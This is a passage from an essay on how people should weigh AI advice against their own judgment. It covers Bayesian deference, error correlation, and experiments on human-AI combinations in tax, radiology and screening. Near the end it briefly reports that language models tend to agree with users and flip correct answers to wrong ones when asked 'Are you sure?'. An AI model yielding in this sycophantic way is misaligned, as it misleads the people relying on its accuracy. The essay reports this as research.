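| 10 | 96.3% | 94.5% |

In the third row, the AI's judgment screens off the user's opinion, and the preemption view is exactly right. In the last row, the user should become slightly more confident in the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. This could happen if the AI's rare mistakes come from badly worded guidance that misleads nearly everyone. A user misled by the same guidance will agree with the AI, so a user who disagrees has probably made some other mistake.

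Two judges can read the same words and still make different mistakes. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who are good at telling male chicks from female ones but can't explain how, and who may respond to different features of the same chick. The tax user can check whether their own errors differ from the AI's by using the old questions from the audit. In 300 questions, the AI will make about 15 errors. If the user got ten or eleven of those 15 questions right, their errors are probably close to independent of the AI's, whereas about four would suggest that the AI's judgment screens theirs off. With only 15 errors the result will be rough, but it is still better evidence than the user's impression of how different their thinking is from the AI's.

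### What the 70% figure leaves out

These calculations treat the user's reasons only as a report that someone who is right 70% of the time has concluded "deductible", and they leave out the guidance itself. Weatherson asks whether people may treat their own evidence in this way. Someone who forms a judgment on evidence E can also consider J, the fact that they made that judgment. Counting both looks like double counting, since they made the judgment only because of E. They could instead count only E, or only J. Weatherson calls counting only J "Judgments Screen Evidence" and argues that several well-known views about disagreement, including Elga's, depend on it.

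Weatherson thinks it is false that J, the fact that a person has made a judgment, replaces E, the evidence they based it on. One of his arguments is that this view leads to a regress. The person will presumably make a new judgment on the basis of J. The fact that they have made the new judgment should then replace J, and so on, until no evidence is left. A defender might reply that a rational person's later judgments will all agree with the first. Weatherson answers with the example of somebody who knows that they are slightly overconfident about baseball. Their credence of 0.75 that the home team will win should be 0.73. But 0.73 is now their credence, and correcting it for overconfidence gives 0.71. Further corrections take it towards 0.5, even if the home team is clearly stronger.

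Weatherson also describes Helen, a doctor twelve hours into her shift. She thinks a patient probably needs a certain drug, but more tests would rule out the possibility that it will harm him. Doctors at this stage of a shift are usually too cautious, and she has no reason to think she is an exception. If her judgment replaced the medical evidence, she should correct for her supposed caution and prescribe the drug without the tests, which would be terrible medicine. This case is less persuasive than the regress argument, because Helen could raise her credence a little and still order the tests. Elsewhere in the paper, he insists that what a doctor should believe does not always determine what she should do.

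If he is right, a user who has read the guidance correctly has better support for their conclusion than the 70% figure suggests. But it is hard to see how they could use this. To give extra weight only to their correct readings, they would need some way to tell them from their misreadings, and both seem correct at the time. When someone sets a weight in advance, their record is the best guide they have. The regress also concerns people's judgments about their own judgments, so it doesn't prevent an AI's judgment from screening off a user's evidence. Whether that happens depends on how the AI's errors and the user's are related.

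### A numerical estimate

Averaging makes more sense for the many questions that call for a number. Suppose a user and an AI each estimate how much tax the user will owe. Both the user's errors and the AI's average out to zero, but their standard deviation (roughly, their typical size) is £500 for the user and £100 for the AI. This year the AI's estimate is £4,000 and the user's is £4,600.

Let w be the weight on the user's estimate and 1 − w the weight on the AI's. In units of £100, the standard deviations are 1 and 5. If the errors are independent, the variance of the combined error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

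(1 − w)² + 25w² = 1 − 2w + 26w²

This is smallest when its slope, −2 + 52w, is zero, so the best weight on the user's opinion is 1/26, or just under 4%. The combined estimate is about £4,023. Its typical error is about £98, so including the user's opinion reduces the AI's typical error by only about £2.

Giving the user's estimate too much weight increases the error far more than giving it too little. The variance returns to 1 when 26w² = 2w, at w = 1/13, so a user who gives their own estimate more than about 8% of the weight does worse than if they had ignored it. Weighting the two estimates equally raises the typical error to about £255, more than two and a half times the AI's.

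Correlation between the errors reduces even the small gain. If the correlation is ρ, the best weight is

w = (1 − 5ρ) / (26 − 10ρ)

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on the user | Typical error with the best weight | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | £98 | £255 |
| 0.1 | 2% | £99.50 | £260 |
| 0.2 | 0 | £100 | £265 |
| 0.5 | −7.1% | £94 | £278 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the user should accept the AI's figure. Above that, the best weight on the user's estimate is negative, so the user should adjust the AI's figure away from their own. With a correlation of 0.5, the best combined estimate is about £3,957, which is below the AI's £4,000 even though the user's figure is above it. This is because the user's errors tend to be in the same direction as the AI's, but larger. If the user's estimate is well above the AI's, it is probably much too high, and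 whatever pushed it up probably pushed the AI's up a little too.

Using a negative weight would be a bad idea without very good evidence about the correlation, since a mistake about it could easily cost more than the £6 to be gained. The best weight reaches zero when the correlation equals the AI's standard deviation divided by the user's, which here is 1/5. As AI advisers improve, a smaller correlation is enough to make the user's own estimate worthless. If the AI's errors were typically a fiftieth the size of the user's, a correlation of 0.02 would be enough.

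### When the user should overrule the AI

With even prior odds and independent errors, the user should side with their own answer whenever they are more reliable than the AI on this sort of question. As with the routine and difficult expenses earlier, an AI that is right 95% of the time on average can be less reliable on hard questions. For example, it would average 95% if it were right about 99% of easy questions, which make up five-sixths of the total, and 75% of hard ones.

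On a hard question, the AI's answer has a likelihood ratio of only 3. If the user is right 70% of the time on these questions too, the AI's answer still has a 56% chance of being right when the two disagree. But suppose the expense is a specialized tool, and the user, who has years of experience with such tools, is right on 80% of the hard questions about them. The user's likelihood ratio is then 4, so the odds on the AI's answer are 3 to 4, and the user should believe their own answer, with a credence of 57%.

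The user must be able to tell that the question is hard. If they are right 70% of the time on easy questions and 80% on hard ones like this, they should overrule the AI only if they were at least 85% sure that the question was hard before learning that they disagreed. Below that, it is too likely that the question is easy and the user has got it wrong. Official guidance that the answer "depends on the facts" might be a good sign that a question is hard. Disagreement with the AI is a poor sign, since it would raise the probability that the question was hard only from 17% to 21% if the user were right 70% of the time on both kinds.

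Elga's general rule is that when you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right if you disagreed in those circumstances. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you might be 80% confident that she would be the mistaken one in a disagreement on a hot day. When such a disagreement happens, you should still be 80% confident that she is mistaken. The circumstances can include how much coffee each of you has drunk or how confident each of you is, but not the detailed reasoning that led you to your answer.

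Without that restriction, people could convince themselves that they are better judges than their advisers. Elga imagines two friends who are equally good at judging close horse races. If one of them thought she was 70% likely to be right each time they disagreed, then after many disagreements she would be almost certain that she was the better judge, even though nobody had told her who won any of the races. Someone who uses an AI for tax advice and treats each disagreement as the AI's error would make the same mistake, and would soon have a long list of supposed errors with no independent evidence for any of them.

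Weatherson objects that someone who can see that an adviser has misapplied the evidence has an excellent reason to think less of the adviser. This is true of people who really can see it. But if the tax user's errors are independent of the AI's, the user is right in only 11% of their disagreements, so their impression that the AI has misapplied the guidance is usually mistaken. Elga's rule does let them use their experience with specialized tools, because they could have cited it before knowing the AI's answer.

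### Doubt about who is the authority

Bokros approaches the dispute by asking which policy makes a person's credences most accurate. She measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the claim's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.95 scores 0.0025 if the claim is true and 0.9025 if it is false. She defines an authority on a claim as someone whose credence in it you expect to be more accurate than your own.

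In her version of the track record argument, a person who defers completely will be exactly as accurate as the authority, and one who doesn't will be less accurate. She thinks anyone who could reliably spot the authority's mistakes about a claim would be better placed than the authority to judge it, and so shouldn't be deferring. She allows an exception for private evidence, which she thinks is rare.

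The tax example seems to be another exception. If the user always has a credence of 0.95 in the AI's answer, their average Brier score is 0.0475. If they use 0.98 when they agree with the AI and 0.89 when they don't, it falls to about 0.0458. The user is much less accurate than the AI and can't identify any of its mistakes, but taking their own opinion into account still makes their credences more accurate, provided that the user's errors and the AI's are independent. Bokros considers something similar in a footnote and replies that one more layperson's verdict would make a negligible difference to an expert. The 3.5% improvement is small, but it refutes the claim that anything short of complete deference makes people less accurate.

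She abandons complete deference for a different reason, which is that people are hardly ever certain who the authority is. Elga had also given this as a reason why complete deference is rarely appropriate. Bokros proposes *weighted deference*. If s is your credence that the adviser is better placed than you on the question, then

new credence = s × (adviser's credence) + (1 − s) × (your own credence)

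A user whose credence in "not deductible" is 0.3, and who is 90% sure that the AI is better placed, should move to 0.885. A user who is 99% sure should move to about 0.94, and one who is 100% sure should defer completely and move to 0.95. Bokros concludes that the total-evidence view is correct in nearly all real cases, because the user's own opinion has some influence unless the user is certain that the AI is better placed. She adds that this influence should usually be almost negligible when a layperson consults an expert.

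The formula shows well how doubts about an adviser should reduce deference, but it is less good at combining opinions because it is a kind of averaging. For example, a user might have a credence of 0.8 in "not deductible" and be 90% sure that the AI is better placed. After learning that the AI's credence was 0.95, the user would end up at 0.935, less confident than the AI despite having independently agreed with it. Bokros warns that the formula doesn't work if the less well-placed person has private evidence. It also doesn't use the information in an independent judgment.

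### Advisers that doubt themselves

Advisers can also be uncertain about their own authority. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert *modest* if it is not certain that its opinions are the ones that deserve deference. An AI might have a credence of 0.8 that an expense is not deductible but think that a better reading of the evidence could support 0.6.

Nobody can defer completely to a modest expert on every question. Suppose an AI is only 70% sure that its credences are the ones to follow. If a user supposes that they are and tries to adopt them all, the user is certain, under that supposition, of something the AI is only 70% sure of. The user's credences therefore differ from the AI's on at least that question.

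The most popular repair is to adopt the credences the adviser would have if it learned that its own credences were the right ones to follow. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too permissive. Suppose that either A or B is true, and that the adviser always gives the true one a credence of only 0.2. If it learned that its credences were the right ones to follow, it could work out which was true, so the rule permits deferring to it. But if someone let it choose between a £1 bet on A and a £1 bet on B for them, it would always choose the losing bet.

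Their own proposal is that you defer to an expert if you would rather have it make any decision for you, using its credences, than make the decision using yours. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that it is equivalent to a principle they call *Total Trust*. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

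If you totally trust an expert and learn that they expect at least 10 centimetres of rain, you should expect at least 10 centimetres too, though you don't have to match their exact figure. It has been proved that you totally trust an expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if you expect it to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) looks for a direct proof of the corresponding result for all of an expert's opinions together.

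Most deference is limited to one domain. *Local Trust* gives the example of a weather service: you should use its forecasts of rain but probably ignore any it makes of Nvidia's share price. Dorst and colleagues find that when deference is limited in this way, a person can prefer an expert's decisions to their own without adopting its credences, even when the expert has no doubts about itself.

We can adapt their example to an AI tax adviser. Suppose there are four equally likely situations. In one, the expense is deductible and the AI is certain that it is. In another, it isn't deductible and the AI is certain that it isn't. In the other two, the AI's credence that the expense is deductible is 0.6, but it is deductible in only one of them. A user who knows all this should have a credence of 0.5 when the AI's is 0.6. But if the alternative is to decide without the AI's help, they should still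 prefer to let it make every decision that depends on whether the expense is deductible, because it is right in the two situations where it is certain.

The power-of-attorney test compares two options, letting the AI decide and deciding alone. A user who can hear the AI's credence before deciding has a third, and will do better still by treating its 0.6 as 0.5. The test therefore leaves open whether the user could improve on the AI by combining its opinion with their own.

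## What happens when people weigh AI advice against their own judgment

The calculations so far assume that people can give their own opinion the right weight. Psychologists had reason to doubt this long before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians with simple statistical formulas at tasks such as predicting which prisoners would reoffend. The formulas did about as well or better in all but one, though Meehl accepted that a clinician may occasionally know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared the two methods across 136 studies and found clinicians clearly more accurate in only eight.

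Even when a formula beats a clinician, it may not be clear what the clinician should do after seeing its answer. In a 2000 paper, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger studied how people use advice from other people. Participants estimated the dates of historical events, saw someone else's estimates and could then revise their own. They tended to give their own estimates more weight than the advice, which psychologists call *egocentric discounting*. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. When the adviser is much better, even giving both estimates equal weight is a serious mistake. In the tax bill example, the best weight on the user's own estimate was under 4%.

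### Is the person with AI better than the AI?

Measuring how well people weigh AI advice against their own judgment takes three scores: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI's advice. Many researchers have measured only the first and last. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people without it, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But in the 171 results that included the AI's own score, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

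The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, especially when the two partners' scores are close, because the better partner is picked after the scores are known. The results also vary widely between experiments. Still, the same team had found much the same pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2024), which covered 106 experiments with mostly older kinds of AI. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone did better, as in the tax example, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below it.

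Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. A simpler explanation may account for part of the difference. In over 95% of the 2024 results, the person made the final decision, and giving one's own opinion too much weight does little harm when that opinion is better than the AI's but a lot when it is worse.

The table gives five examples. The hotel reviews and the birds come from a single study, described by Vaccaro and colleagues, with the same participant pool and an AI that was equally accurate at both tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, with or without GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate*, another randomized trial, 70 clinicians used a customized GPT that compared their diagnosis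 with its own and commented on where the two differed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions after seeing two AIs' answers.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, with GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, with a customized GPT | 75% | 90% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if the clinician did |
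| Answering questions, with two AIs | just over a third | about three quarters, taking the better AI on each question | 82% |

With the hotel reviews, people gained 14 percentage points from the AI but would have gained 18 by copying it. By the earlier formula for random overruling, they did as badly as if they had overruled the AI in a random 22% of their disagreements with it. With the birds, participants did far better than they could have by overruling the AI at random, however often. If their errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of the two was right about 95% of the photographs, and the participants got 90% right.

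Goh's doctors hardly improved when they used GPT-4, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors without it. The trial was small, and its results are compatible with a gain of up to 8 points from using GPT-4. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but they didn't test these explanations. The clinicians with the customized GPT did improve, and their scores did not differ significantly from the AI's 90%. The customized system might have helped by making them look at each disagreement, but the trials differed in other ways too.

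The question-answering teams are the best evidence that a much weaker partner can add something. The people knew the answer to only about a third of the questions, but they could often recognize a correct one. Only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both AIs' answers. However, each AI was right only a little over half the time on average, so there were far more mistakes to catch than with a tax AI that is right 95% of the time.

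### What people do when they disagree with the AI

If a person keeps their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, their advantage or disadvantage comes entirely from how they settle disagreements. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues reanalysed over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time.

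In every 100 cases, people disagreed with the AI in about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of those where it was wrong. They therefore ended up right in about 17 or 18 of the 34, compared with 13 if they had always kept their own answer and 21 if they had always followed the AI. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they accepted 34% of the good advice and only 20% of the bad, but they still rejected far too much good advice.

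Berger and colleagues recommend that the person and the AI answer separately, and that a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settle any disagreement. In all ten datasets they used, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. At these average rates, the method gives about 21 correct answers in 34 disagreements, the same as always following the AI. So the second opinion helped mostly by keeping people's reluctance to change their minds from affecting the final answer, and it took another person's time.

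### Two mistakes in reading X-rays

Radiologists are more like the tax user than most study participants are, because they have expertise and sometimes information that the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They reported a probability for each condition and recommended whether to treat or follow up.

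The researchers measured how well each radiologist separated patients who had a condition from those who didn't, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own assessment would have scored 0.88. Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. Accuracy here means agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. If the AI was right where the five were wrong, this method would have lowered its score.

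The radiologists moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing its predictions helped them when it was confident that a condition was absent and harmed them when it was unsure, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues found that a combination of two mistakes explained this pattern best.

One mistake was *automation neglect*, or giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with one's own. In the model that best fits the data, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88. Each likelihood ratio is raised to the power of its weight. In the tax example, these weights would shrink the AI's likelihood ratio from 19 to 19^0.26, or about 2.15, and the user's from 7/3 to about 2.11. After a disagreement, the user would then have a credence of about 0.505 in the AI's answer, but the correct figure is 0.89 if the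 errors are independent.

The AI's advice sometimes did harm because people treated its prediction as evidence separate from their own, when both came largely from the same X-ray. Giving the advice too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, since someone who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, though not far enough.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the probability at 50%, then learns that the AI's estimate is 30%. If the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow on the same image, the radiologist should probably become less confident. But if the radiologist treats the estimate as separate evidence, it seems to support the diagnosis, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. Giving both full weight would then raise the radiologist's probability to 79%. In 22.5% of assessments, the AI's prediction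 supported the diagnosis when taken alone but counted against it given the radiologist's own reading, or the reverse. Seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists less accurate in these cases, although using it correctly would have made them more accurate.

A user who neglects the AI's answer should give it more weight, but doing so could make things worse for a user who counts shared evidence twice. That user has to ask what the AI has seen that they haven't. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how the radiologists behaved, it would be best to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction.

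### Following wrong answers

People can also accept AI advice too readily. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave 2026) describes three experiments on *cognitive surrender*, its term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 1,372 participants answered seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

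Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, in random order, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the problems right. People who had access to it got 71% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% right when it was set to answer wrongly. Those who consulted it followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than people without it, by about 12 points out of 100, though about half its answers were wrong.

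In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% for the others, and accepted slightly more of the correct ones. Because the group got both payment and feedback, either might be responsible. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of the 2024 meta-analysis, also identifies feedback as a promising way to improve human–AI combinations, along with explanations from the AI.

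When people form an opinion probably explains much of the difference between these results and the evidence that people discount advice. In the advice studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who disagreed with the advice already had an answer of their own to defend. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before working anything out, so many of them may never have had an opinion to weigh against its answer.

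Asking for human help only when the AI is unsure does not remove the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looks at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it had got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions it had got right, but produced no significant gain on the questions it had got wrong. On those, people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more often than not.

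### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest of the trials took place in ordinary medical practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

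Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial showed that radiologists did better with AI than without it. But because it did not test AI alone, it doesn't show whether the radiologists' judgment improved or worsened the AI's results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues 2026) covers a different trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists. That met the trial's standard for being no worse. But accuracy varied so much between the studies in the review that Ciurescu and colleagues recommend using AI as a second reader and to sort cases, and advise against replacing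 radiologists with it.

The Swedish result also depends on more than how radiologists weighed the AI's opinion, because the system determined how many of them looked at each image. This division of work may partly explain why the combination succeeded. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that the experiments may have differed in other ways.

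### Finding these errors in one's own record

A user can look for both errors by writing down, for each question, their own answer before seeing the AI's, the AI's answer, their final answer and, once they learn it, the correct answer.

People who want to know whether overruling an AI lowers their accuracy should look only at the times they overruled it and count how often they were right. On yes-or-no questions, overruling helps if they were right more than half the time. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were right about 43% of the time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice based on several kinds of data, participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI was right in about two-thirds of those. They would have got at least 11 more answers right in every 100 by always following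 it.

A fairly short record can be enough to reveal the problem. If overruling the AI were no better or worse than following it, a user who overruled it 20 times would have only about a 2% chance of being right five times or fewer. The record has to include the times the user was wrong, which people may be less inclined to remember.

Users can detect over-reliance by comparing how often they accept the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. On yes-or-no questions, a user who answers independently and is right 70% of the time will agree with 70% of the AI's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If the two rates are nearly equal after the user has seen the AI's answers, the user's own judgment is no longer helping them catch the AI's mistakes.

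| Participants | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 93% | 80% | 13 points |
| Shaw and Nave, 30 seconds per problem | 67% | 72% | −5 points |
| Shaw and Nave, with payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 34 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, one presentation of the advice | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, another presentation | 77% | 65% | 13 points |

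In the last two rows, changing how the AI presented its advice made people accept more of it, but they became hardly any better at telling correct advice from wrong. Someone who looked only at the first column might think they had improved, so the user needs both rates.

Users who accept an AI's wrong answers as often as its right ones are not always making a mistake. A user who follows the tax AI every time accepts all of its answers, right and wrong, and still scores 95%. Equal rates matter more when the adviser is mediocre, or when someone else is relying on the user to catch its mistakes. An accountant paid to check the AI's answers for a client is not doing the job if they approve wrong answers as often as right ones. With an AI this reliable, it takes a long record to tell whether the rates differ, because there are few errors to catch.

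### What the experiments say about rationality

The experiments give people good reason to distrust how they weigh the evidence when an adviser is clearly better than they are. This supports the track record argument as practical advice, but it does not show that people's own reasons are worthless. The radiologists had information that would have improved on the AI's predictions, but they failed to benefit because they combined it badly. On the total-evidence view, their mistake was in how they used the evidence they had.

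Shaw and Nave's participants may have been rational to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. They did not know that the experimenters had told it to give wrong answers, and they may well have used chatbots that usually solve such problems. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". The participants' added confidence seems harder to defend, because they could have checked most of the answers with a little arithmetic.

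The radiologists had less excuse for neglecting the AI, because they had read how its accuracy compared with radiologists' and had seen fifty examples of its predictions. In a later survey, only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked.

Most of the experiments cannot settle the dispute between the preemption and total-evidence views, because the researchers scored only final answers, and both views recommend the same answer on questions like the tax one. To find out which view leads to better credences, researchers would have to ask people for probabilities, as Agarwal and colleagues did, and compare them with how often the AI is right.

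The effect on individuals can also differ from the average. Seeing the AI's predictions made 48% of the radiologists more accurate, even though average accuracy did not change. Neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy tended to gain more.

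## When checking for oneself adds information

A user who disagrees with the tax AI can keep a credence of 0.89 in its answer or investigate further. Investigating gives them a new reason to doubt the answer only if what they find is more likely when the answer is wrong than when it is right. If they would find the same thing either way, they learn nothing about the answer, however long they spend on it.

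### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose that an AI more reliable than the one in the running example is wrong once in 100 answers. Its user has a quick check, such as comparing the answer with a similar past case, which flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. In 10,000 answers, the check flags 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 990 of the 9,900 right ones, so 5.7% of the 1,050 flagged answers are wrong. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 answers, only 0.6% of the flagged answers are wrong.

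The table adds the tax AI's error rate of 5% and a strict check that flags 99% of wrong answers and 0.1% of right ones.

| AI's error rate | Chance of error if the quick check flags the answer | Chance of error if the quick check passes it | Chance of error if the strict check flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 2.3% | 98% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.45% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 50% |

A flag from the quick check has a likelihood ratio of 6 (60% divided by 10%), so it multiplies the odds of an error by six. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a flag justifies a closer look but not a reversal. Out of 10,000 answers, a user who reversed every flagged one would spoil 990 right answers to correct 60 wrong ones. A reversal on a yes-or-no question is justified only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds that the AI is right, which here are 99 to 1. Three flags from separate, equally good checks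 would be enough, since 6 × 6 × 6 is 216, but only if the checks tend to raise false alarms about different answers.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more errors. If the quick check flagged every wrong answer, still only 9% of flagged answers would be wrong. If it flagged 60% of wrong answers, as before, but 1% of right ones, 38% of flagged answers would be wrong. By this standard, the tax user's own reading of the guidance is a poor check, because it conflicts with 70% of the AI's wrong answers but also with 30% of its right ones.

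### Good's theorem and the cost of looking

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision if the person deciding will use it rationally. They can still do whatever they would have done without the evidence, and they may find a reason to do something better.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a closely related result. Before a person looks, their expected credence after looking equals their present credence, so sticking to their planned action has the same expected payoff whether they look or not. Looking is therefore valuable only because some results would make them switch to a better action. If no possible result would make them switch, the evidence is worth nothing to them, even if it would improve their credences.

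For example, suppose the AI that is wrong once in 100 answers tells a user that an expense is not deductible. Claiming the expense would save £1,000 in tax if it is deductible and lead to a £500 penalty if it isn't. An accountant who is always right charges £30. Before any check, the accountant would save the user £10 on average (1% of £1,000), which doesn't cover the fee. After a flag from the quick check, the expected saving is £57, so the advice is worth paying for. Even after the flag, claiming the expense without advice would lose more than £400 on average.

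The quick check flags 10.5% of answers, and each flag is worth about £27 after the accountant's fee, so the check is worth about £2.85 per question. A user who would need half an hour to do the check should probably skip it. If the AI were wrong only once in 1,000 answers, even a flagged answer would not justify the fee, so the check would be worth nothing.

False alarms also take up other people's time. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* describes a chest X-ray system in clinical use that disagreed with radiologists in 6.5% of cases. A second reading for every disagreement would add 65 readings per 1,000 cases.

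Shah and colleagues also used chest X-rays to show how much the value of the same opinion depends on the decision. They combined an AI's predictions with those of five radiologists for each of five conditions, which gave 25 pairs of a radiologist and a condition. When false positives and missed conditions were treated as equally bad, the radiologist's opinion had some value in all 25 pairs. When a false positive was treated as five times as bad as a missed condition, it had value in only seven. Even in the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion changed the best action only 3% of the time.

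A user with time to check only a few answers should therefore choose those where a plausible result of the check would change what they do. When all errors counted equally and there was enough time to review 10% of the X-rays, Shah and colleagues gained almost twice as much by choosing cases this way as by choosing those where the radiologist would probably add the most information.

Good's assumption that people use evidence rationally is often false. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were shown the AI's predictions but became no more accurate on average. A user who can't resist reversing the answers that the quick check flags might do better without it.

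### Facts the AI does not have

Paul Meehl's example of a decisive fact that a formula leaves out is a broken leg. A formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. A psychologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a cast that will not fit into a cinema seat. The psychologist should overrule the formula, however good its record, because that record comes mostly from people whose legs were not broken.

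The case is so clear because the psychologist is sure of the fact, needs no special skill to see what follows from it, and knows that the formula ignores it. Few exceptions are like this. If the psychologist had noticed only that the professor looked tired, and people who stay at home are twice as likely to look tired as those who go out, the probability would fall from 90% to 82%, and the prediction would not change. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones.

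Medicine has real cases of this kind. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, discuss the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates the risk to a patient with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Blood thinners can make such bleeding much worse, but the score doesn't include them. A patient's medical record may not list them either, but a doctor can ask the patient about them.

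The tax user's forgotten invoice is private evidence too, and it meets Lange's condition for withholding deference. Showing the invoice to the AI and asking again is usually the best response and the easiest way to follow Elga's rule for gurus.

The user should mention the invoice without saying which answer they hope for, preferably in a new conversation, because language models tend to agree with their users. Asking again without new evidence can make the answer less accurate. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a test in which researchers asked ten language models "Are you sure?" about their diagnoses. The models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If the user worries that the AI would change its answer whatever they said, they could mention an irrelevant fact instead, such as the colour of the desk.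 If the answer changes then too, the change after the invoice is little evidence that the invoice mattered.

Some private evidence is hard to pass on. A doctor may notice that a patient seems much sicker than last week without being able to say why. In that case the doctor has to weigh the evidence personally, or order a test whose result the AI can use.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

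A person can be much worse than an AI at finding an answer and still be an excellent judge of whether it is right, if the answer is easy to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 could take someone half an hour with pencil and paper, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes a minute.

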